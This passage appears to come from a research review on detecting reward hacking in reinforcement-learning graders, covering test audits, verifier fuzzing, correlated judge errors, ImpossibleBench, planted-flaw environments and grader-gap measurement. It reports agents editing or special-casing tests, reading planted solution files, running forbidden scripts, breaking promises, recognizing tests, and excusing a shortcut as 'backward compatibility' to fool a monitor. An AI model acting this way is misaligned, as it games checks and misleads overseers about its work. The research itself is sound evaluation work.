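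Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found a much higher rate of bad tests. When a language model wrote tests to block known wrong patches on the same benchmark, 61.9% of its tests failed the official patch. A developer who ran these tests only on suspicious patches would have counted many of the failures as cheating. Asking another model whether the tests worked was unreliable, since 30 of the 61 favorable verdicts that Rajan could check by running the code were wrong.

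### Honest mistakes

Even a correct rejection doesn't show that the system learned to exploit the original grader's mistake. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and classified 47% as logic errors and 35% as incomplete fixes, the same kinds of mistake a programmer makes when overlooking a case. (They give 46% and 29% in later conference slides.)

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied this problem in a small language model as it trained on 250 short programming tasks. The reward came from the original tests, about three per task. Zhang then ran about a hundred extra tests per task on the rewarded programs and audited all 2,821 that failed. Only 47.57% were definitely wrong. In the remaining cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs that the task did not allow, required a different convention or hit time and memory limits. An early version of the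 audit put the share of wrong programs at 68.84%, but this fell as Zhang found more faults in the extra tests.

The wrong programs looked like honest attempts, and a search for signs of deliberate exploitation found none. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests did not measurably grow during training, and the untrained model already produced most of the same wrong outputs. Zhang concludes that training mostly rewarded mistakes the model was already making. The experiment covered only 400 training steps on small models, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the tests.

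Comparing against the untrained model is useful whenever behavior is re-scored. A failure that becomes more common after training with the flawed grader, but not after training with an accurate one, is much better evidence of learned exploitation than a failure that was just as common before training. By this standard, the wrong-drawer failures were exploitation, but Zhang's programs were not.

Reading the solutions can help too. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave each of three commercial coding agents 145 clearly specified programming problems. They hid about 30% of each problem's tests and ran them after the agents had finished. By their figures, nine solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two were clear reward hacking, three were heuristics that worked for only some inputs, and four were legitimate attempts that missed an edge case or ran too slowly.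 Three more heuristics passed the hidden tests as well, because the hidden tests had the same gaps as the visible ones.

Rajan examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and ended up in the training data for an open coding agent. The code of one patch left little doubt that it exploited the tests, because it recognized their random seeds and returned answers from a table. Most unusual patches were less clear. In all, 169 patches behaved differently from the reference patch on a case that the task described. A reviewing model judged 60 of these wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model agreed about 56 of the 60 and marked another 32 as wrong. No person reviewed any of them.

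### Searching for false positives before training

A developer can test a grader without waiting for a suspicious behavior, by writing wrong answers and seeing which ones it accepts. Software testers call this fuzzing when they feed a program large numbers of awkward inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to the programs that check answers during reinforcement learning.

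Ray's system takes simple tasks with known answers and generates many kinds of faulty responses, such as ones with two contradictory answers or code that prints the expected output without computing it. A loose verifier and a stricter one then score each response, and the system records every response that only the loose one accepts. These disagreements suggest specific fixes. One loose verifier for arithmetic accepted a response if its first number was correct, and it passed 100 of 120 wrong responses. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and stricter treatment of numbers reduced it to zero.

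Ray deliberately built the faults into the loose verifiers, so these figures don't show how common such faults are. In a more informative test of existing software, a widely available checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 responses that Ray counted as wrong. In all ten, the correct value appeared in a sentence but not as a marked final answer. Whether this is a flaw depends on the format the developer requires.

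Another checker accepted none of the 60 incorrect responses and all 40 correct ones, although it could read fewer of the formats. A third accepted none of 80 faulty requests to software tools, but only because it failed to read any of them, so this result is no evidence that it can recognize a faulty request.

Fuzzing takes few resources and can find a flaw before a policy does. In Ray's tests, a simple search found an exploit of the loose arithmetic verifier within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. But fuzzing finds only the kinds of error its author thought to generate, and a policy can find others during training.

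### What a valid test requires

Suppose a developer re-scores behaviors that the original grader accepted and flags those that the changed grader rejects. Let D be the detection rate, the probability that the test flags an exploit, and F the false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a genuine success. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{flag})}{P(\text{genuine} \mid \text{flag})} = \frac{P(\text{exploit})}{P(\text{genuine})} \cdot \frac{D}{F}$$

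If the changed grader still accepts the behavior, the last factor is (1 − D)/(1 − F) instead. Both results are informative only if D is high and F is low. The change must therefore affect the suspected flaw, or D will be low, and the changed grader must still accept genuine success, or F will be high.

The drawer experiment includes changes that fail each requirement. The rows where the instruction changes come from a larger set of runs that includes trained policies.

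| Change | Successes | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Other drawers put back | .64 to .61 | .61 to .19 |
| Instruction names the top drawer | .68 to .75 | .62 to .60 |
| Instruction asks for a cup | .68 to .01 | .62 to .02 |
| Score removed if another object moved | 85 of 88 lose their score | All lose their score |

Changing the instruction to name the top drawer doesn't expose the wrong-drawer runs, because Robometer's score depends little on which drawer the instruction names. Luo and colleagues also subtracted the score under the new instruction from the original score, but the difference ranked a success above a wrong-drawer failure only 19% of the time. Changing the instruction to ask for a cup and removing the score after any movement both reject nearly everything instead.

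The scores of suspicious behaviors alone cannot reveal that defect. The developer also needs known successes, such as official patches or runs in which the simulator confirms that the right drawer opened. If the changed grader accepts all n of them, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is

$$F_{\max} = 1 - .05^{1/n}$$

If a test accepts all 20 known successes, its true rate of wrongly rejecting successes could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes 59 known successes, all accepted. The successes should also vary, because a test might accept the official patch every time and reject every correct patch that takes a different approach.

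Researchers can use known failures to estimate the detection rate in the same way. Ray's tool and code tests had only wrong responses, so they could measure how many the strict verifiers caught but not how many correct responses the verifiers would reject, and a verifier that rejected everything would have done equally well.

### Unstable graders and false alarms

A grader can also score the same behavior differently when only the wording of the instruction changes. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) collected 2,390 test cases, each a robot recording with several rewordings of its instruction. A typical pair was "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". Three language models all had to rate each rewording as keeping the original meaning.

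The graders scored progress from 1 to 5, and the team counted 1 and 2 as failure and 4 and 5 as success. The flip rate is the share of rewordings that reversed the verdict given under the original instruction. The crossing rate is the share of cases in which the same recording counted as a failure under one rewording and a success under another. These are the results for the hardest kind of rewording, which replaced a description of the action with one of the goal, or vice versa.

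| Grader | Flip rate | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7% | 16.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 10.1% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 26.4% | 60.7% |

If a developer rewords the grader's instruction to test a suspicious behavior, a reversed verdict may come from the grader's sensitivity to wording rather than from an exploit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accepted behaviors are exploits and the test detects 80% of them. The rates at which rewording flips verdicts can serve as rough false-alarm rates, although they include reversals in both directions.

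| Grader | Exploits flagged | Genuine successes flagged | Share of flags that are exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 80 | 38 | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 238 | 25% |

With the less stable grader, three out of four flags are false alarms. The grader's instability has much less effect on the share of exploits among behaviors that pass. That share is about 2.3% with the more stable grader and 2.9% with the less stable one, compared with 10% before the test.

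The developer can still estimate how common exploits are, even if she cannot tell which behaviors they are. If the test flags a share φ of all behaviors, the share of exploits is

$$p = \frac{\varphi - F}{D - F}$$

For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, φ is .318, and the formula gives (.318 − .264)/(.800 − .264), or about .10. The estimate is sensitive to errors in the false-alarm rate, F. If the developer used .30 for F instead of .264, she would estimate that about 4% of the behaviors were exploits.

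She can measure F by making a change that should affect neither exploits nor genuine successes, as Luo and colleagues did when they rendered the same scene twice. Trying many rewordings and treating any reversal as suspicious would make matters worse, as the crossing rates show. It is better to average the scores over several rewordings, which reduced contradictions for every grader Jeung and colleagues tried it on but did not eliminate them.

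A stable grader can still be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely changed its verdict, but its scores were off by about one point on average. RoboReward-8B was stable and fairly accurate in this study, yet in the drawer experiment it rewarded opening the wrong drawer. Rewording the instruction would probably not have exposed that error, because the drawer named in the instruction had little effect on the grader's score.

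## Replacing the grader or setting it against the task

Altering the images a grader scores or making its rules stricter may leave some of its old weaknesses in place. A developer can instead have a different grader score the same behavior. The developer can also build tasks in which the agent cannot both follow the instructions and satisfy the grader, and see which one it does.

### Test results and maintainers' decisions

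In March 2026 METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared automated tests with human judgment on software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for three open-source projects. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers said whether they would merge each patch without knowing who had written it.

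METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so they evidently reject a good deal of acceptable work. METR therefore divided each agent's merge rate by 0.68. For example, an agent with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

On average, the agents' test pass rate was 34.9 percentage points above their merge rate before this adjustment and 24.2 points above it afterward. Together, these gaps imply that a little under 60% of the agents' attempts passed the tests and a little under a quarter would have been merged.

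This gap doesn't prove that the agents exploited the tests. Maintainers rejected some patches for failing to fix the problem or breaking other code, but they rejected others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, and those patches may still fix the bug. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a review. And a patch that fails to fix the bug may be an honest mistake, like most of the wrong programs that Zhang audited.

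A single rejection is weak evidence of an exploit, because the maintainers' false-alarm rate, estimated from the reference patches, is about .32. Suppose that 10% of the patches that pass the tests are exploits and that maintainers would reject 90% of those. A rejection then multiplies the odds of an exploit by .90/.32, or about 2.8, which raises its probability from 10% to 24%. An acceptance is more informative, since it lowers the probability to 1.6%. Maintainers may also judge the style of AI patches more harshly than that of the reference patches, which would make a rejection even weaker evidence.

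### When a second grader adds evidence

A second grader adds evidence if it is unlikely to make the first grader's error on the behavior in question. Different developers built Robometer and RoboReward-8B, but both rewarded opening the wrong drawer, so one would have been a poor check on the other.

Suppose the odds are again 7 to 1 in favor of a legitimate solution over a shared-channel exploit. Each of three judges accepts a legitimate solution with probability .9 and the exploit with probability .2. The table gives the odds after each approval, both for judges that err independently and for judges that always return the same verdict.

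| Approvals | Odds, independent errors | Odds, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 142 | 31.5 |
| 3 | 638 | 31.5 |

Each independent approval multiplies the odds by .9/.2, or 4.5. If the verdicts are always identical, the developer knows the second and third as soon as she has seen the first.

The example changes if one of the judges supplied the reward in training. A policy learns an exploit because that judge accepts it, so we should assume the probability of acceptance is close to 1. The judge's approval then multiplies the odds by only .9. If the other two judges err independently, three approvals still raise the odds to about 128. If they share the first judge's blind spot, the odds end at 6.3, slightly below where they started, and adding judges is no better than adding environments.

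### How often AI graders share errors

Developers often try to make a reward harder to exploit by averaging an ensemble of several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this works. The researchers pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then trained each copy five times to predict human preferences or factual accuracy. The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when the researchers selected the responses that one model scored highest, the other models scored them lower, especially models trained from a different pretrained copy.

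Ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Those whose members had different pretraining reduced it more than those whose members differed only in the final training. Summaries still became too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was for general quality, because every member made the same mistake.

Later studies found shared errors among models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. A model acting as a judge also tends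 to mark a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake, which led judges to overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that nine judges all gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rated a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%). It is therefore not enough to avoid having a model grade itself. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

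We can express the cost of shared errors as a number of independent judges. Let ρ be the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each judge's error has variance σ², the variance of the average error of n judges is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1 + (n-1)\rho\big)$$

The same variance would result from a smaller number of independent judges:

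$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of .39 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. They all gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong.

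Some of these items are hard even for people, but Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall from what independent judges would have achieved. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall. All nine judges shared about one in six of a typical judge's errors. If one in six exploits likewise fooled every available judge, the odds in our example could not rise above about 42 to 1, no matter how many judges approved.

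The strongest judges may be the least independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was .56, and two of them erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If each is wrong 8% of the time, then when one errs, another makes the same error about 60% of the time. Agreement from a second judge then multiplies the odds that the first is right by about 1.6, compared with 11.5 if their errors were independent.

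Judges from different companies were about as correlated as judges from the same company. Strong judges' errors were far less correlated with those of small open models (.07 on average). Adding five small models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote of this mixed panel was slightly less accurate than that of the three strongest judges (91.5% versus 93.3%). Adding independent judges therefore helps only if they are also competent. Even a different type of judge may not help, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge.

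An average correlation can also mislead a developer about a particular exploit. Hossain and colleagues show that when errors are concentrated in a subgroup of judges, the measured correlation can fall even as the majority's decisions become less reliable. Training adds to this concern because a policy trained against a panel gets the most reward where the judges' errors coincide, however rare those cases were before training. Staging the suspected exploit is a better check, as it is with a changed grader. A developer can also choose a grader that uses a different source of information, such as the drawers' positions instead of images.

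### Tests that contradict the instructions

A developer can also change the task so that no legitimate solution can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. It uses a language model to alter the unit tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. The one-off version changes a single expected value, so a function that should return 2 for certain inputs might pass only if it returns 3. The conflicting version keeps the original test and adds the altered one, so the tests require two different results for the same input.

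The agent can read and edit the tests, but it is instructed to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. If it passes the altered tests anyway, it must have taken a shortcut. To check the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the official patch and an empty patch, and removed any altered test that either patch passed.

On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, pass rates ranged from 39% for OpenAI's o3 to 76% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also passed 54% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognized a particular test, or that counted its calls so that it could return two different outputs for the same input. In one task, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any text. The same trick would work in any project whose tests only compare text, so a transfer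 test there would not expose it.

The rates depend heavily on the circumstances. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents stop and ask for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, though agents solved fewer of the original tasks. The loosest instructions told the agent both to follow the description and to pass all tests, so an agent that passed was partly doing as it was told. The high rates under strict instructions are better evidence of a willingness to exploit the tests.

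Because every pass is a known shortcut, the tasks can also be used to measure how well another grader detects shortcuts. *ImpossibleBench* reports that two Claude models monitoring records of the agents' work caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts in the short problems but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects. In one project, the agent had to replace an outdated option name, but the altered test required the old name to take priority. The agent first wrote the correct code, but after the test failed, it reversed the priority and called this "backward compatibility", an excuse the monitor accepted.

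### Flaws planted on purpose

Contradictory tests show whether an agent will force a pass when it cannot earn one. Most real exploits occur in tasks that also have a legitimate solution. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, reproduce this situation by planting flaws in ordinary tasks and recording whether the agent uses them. They started with text games such as Wordle and Battleship and gave the agent access to a simulated file system. It contained four kinds of flaw:

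- a hidden file with the solution
- the game's source code, with a bug that the agent can exploit
- a file with the opponent's instructions
- a file through which the agent can insert text into what the opponent reads

The program that runs the game flags any use of a flaw, so nobody has to interpret the agent's reasoning. Across twelve models, agents exploited the bug in 34.8% of runs and read the hidden solution in 12.7%. They read the opponent's instructions in 17.5% and tampered with the opponent's text in 3.8%. In follow-up experiments with up to five models, agents used the flaws more often in harder games, and an agent that had used one almost always used one again in later games. Forbidding this behavior reduced it but did not eliminate it.

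*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, by Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), applies the method to 89 realistic computing tasks. Each task contains a folder named "admin" with the official solution and the tests, and software logs any access to those files. The researchers varied how much they told the agent about the leak. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened or changed a planted file.

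| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid an information leak | Don't access solutions or tests | Don't read the admin folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

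The folder is in the same place in all 89 tasks, so an agent that copies the official solution can do well in every one. Testing transfer from one task to another would not expose the copying, but the access log does.

The log reliably records which files the agent opened, but not why. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but does not forbid reading them, so an agent without a warning could reasonably think that reading them was allowed. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them. The figures under an explicit prohibition are easier to interpret, though even there GLM-5.2 ran the forbidden scripts, reasoning that the rule covered only reading them. The log also misses every exploit the researchers did not plant, so Roth and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound on all exploitation.

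### From a planted flaw to an unknown one

A developer who runs such a test usually wants to know how the system would treat a flaw that nobody has found yet. The available evidence suggests that behavior on planted flaws predicts this poorly. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni also ran four of their models on ImpossibleBench and on EvilGenie, a set of programming problems from Gabor and colleagues. They exploited 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks but at most 2% of the EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three models but had the lowest exploit rate on ImpossibleBench.

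Rates differ between kinds of flaw even within the text games. GPT-5.4 never read the hidden solution but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and tampered with the opponent's text in 5.7%. Across the twelve models, the published rates for hidden solutions and for bugs correlate at about .01. With so few models and runs, the true correlation could be well above zero, but a developer could not safely use one rate to predict the other.

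Some flaws are easier for agents to find than others, which probably explains part of this. An agent may come across a folder with the solution while listing files, but it has to read source code carefully to find a bug. A low rate can mean that the agent declined to use the flaw or never noticed it.

Some patterns held in both the text games and the computing tasks. Agents exploited flaws more often in harder tasks, and general warnings helped, except with Gemini. Planted flaws can therefore help a developer choose instructions and decide which tasks to inspect most closely. A high rate of exploitation is also clear evidence that a system will exploit at least one kind of flaw, but a low rate is weak evidence about other kinds. Roth, Samanta and colleagues conclude that behavior in one setting does not predict behavior in another.

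### Changing what the system believes about the grader

The next experiment keeps the tasks the same and changes what the model believes about its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how far a model's behavior depends on what it thinks the grader rewards. They could not measure this from ordinary behavior, because a model that aims to satisfy the grader and a model that aims to do what its developers want act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

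The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals. The documents for one copy described a grader that rewards a feature f and users who prefer the alternative. The documents for the other copy reversed the two preferences. For example, f might be the use of list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and the alternative might be ordinary loops. If G stands for the grader and D for the opposing party, the measure is

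$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each rate is the share of a copy's programs that contain f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The method needs a second party with the opposing preference because, in early trials with one party at a time, models inferred that other parties shared the preference they had read about. In that case, a model that adopts the grader's style may simply think that users like it too. The documents also never describe how AI models respond to the preferences, so the copies have no example to imitate.

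The team applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoint whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. When those three were set against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not just become more responsive to documents in general.

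A second experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
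|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test in which the model could falsify a report showed the same pattern.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes tests of the measure on models with known aims. The team trained three models, each to please a particular party. Two sided with their party on all four sets of tasks, but the third, trained to please users, did so on only one. The gap was also larger in models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests. For one open model, it rose from 33 to 86 points on the choice between list comprehensions and loops, and for another from 2 to 15.

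The main result still comes from a single training run, and the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main sets of coding tasks. The effect also did not reproduce in Olmo 3, so it may not occur in all such training.

### Aims and solutions

Reward-seeking and exploiting are different, so the grader gap is evidence about what a system aims at, not about whether a particular solution is an exploit. A model could show a gap by choosing list comprehensions over loops to suit the grader, but its program can be just as correct. Conversely, Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that marks difficult tests as skipped out of habit, without considering the grader. This model could cheat and still have no gap.

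A large grader gap can still affect how a developer interprets a surprising success. Suppose it leads her to lower the odds of a legitimate solution from 7:1 to 2:1 before she examines the behavior. If the behavior then passes a test like the side camera, which multiplies the odds by 9, they rise to 18:1. The gap changed her starting odds, but only the test provided evidence about this particular behavior.

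### Systems that recognize the test

A system may behave differently because it realizes it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they told models what the grader preferred. One model chose the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that choice, and GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between the grader and the user as a test. Both models appeared to favor users, but at least the first was still trying to please a grader.

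This is one reason the team taught the preferences through training instead of stating them in the task. They searched the copies' written reasoning for doubts about the invented facts and found no clear case, but a model might have doubts it does not write down. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models, which might notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

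Recognizing the test would probably shrink the gap. If a model recognizes the test in half of all runs, and in those runs acts the same way whatever it has learned about the grader, a true gap of 78 points would appear as 39. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model does not aim at reward, but recognition doesn't explain why the gap grew during training. The late checkpoint was presumably at least as able to recognize a test as the early one, yet its gap was much larger.

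An agent that recognizes a planted flaw or an impossible task as a test could exploit it more often or less often. If it suspects a trap, it may leave the planted folder alone, but if it takes contradictory tests for an artificial puzzle, it may decide that the goal is to pass them. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the planted files more often after a general warning. In one run with the warning, it considered whether the official solution was the vulnerability described and concluded that using the solution was the intended approach.

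Reading a model's reasoning can reveal only some of these cases. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the sampled episodes. In some of those episodes, neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
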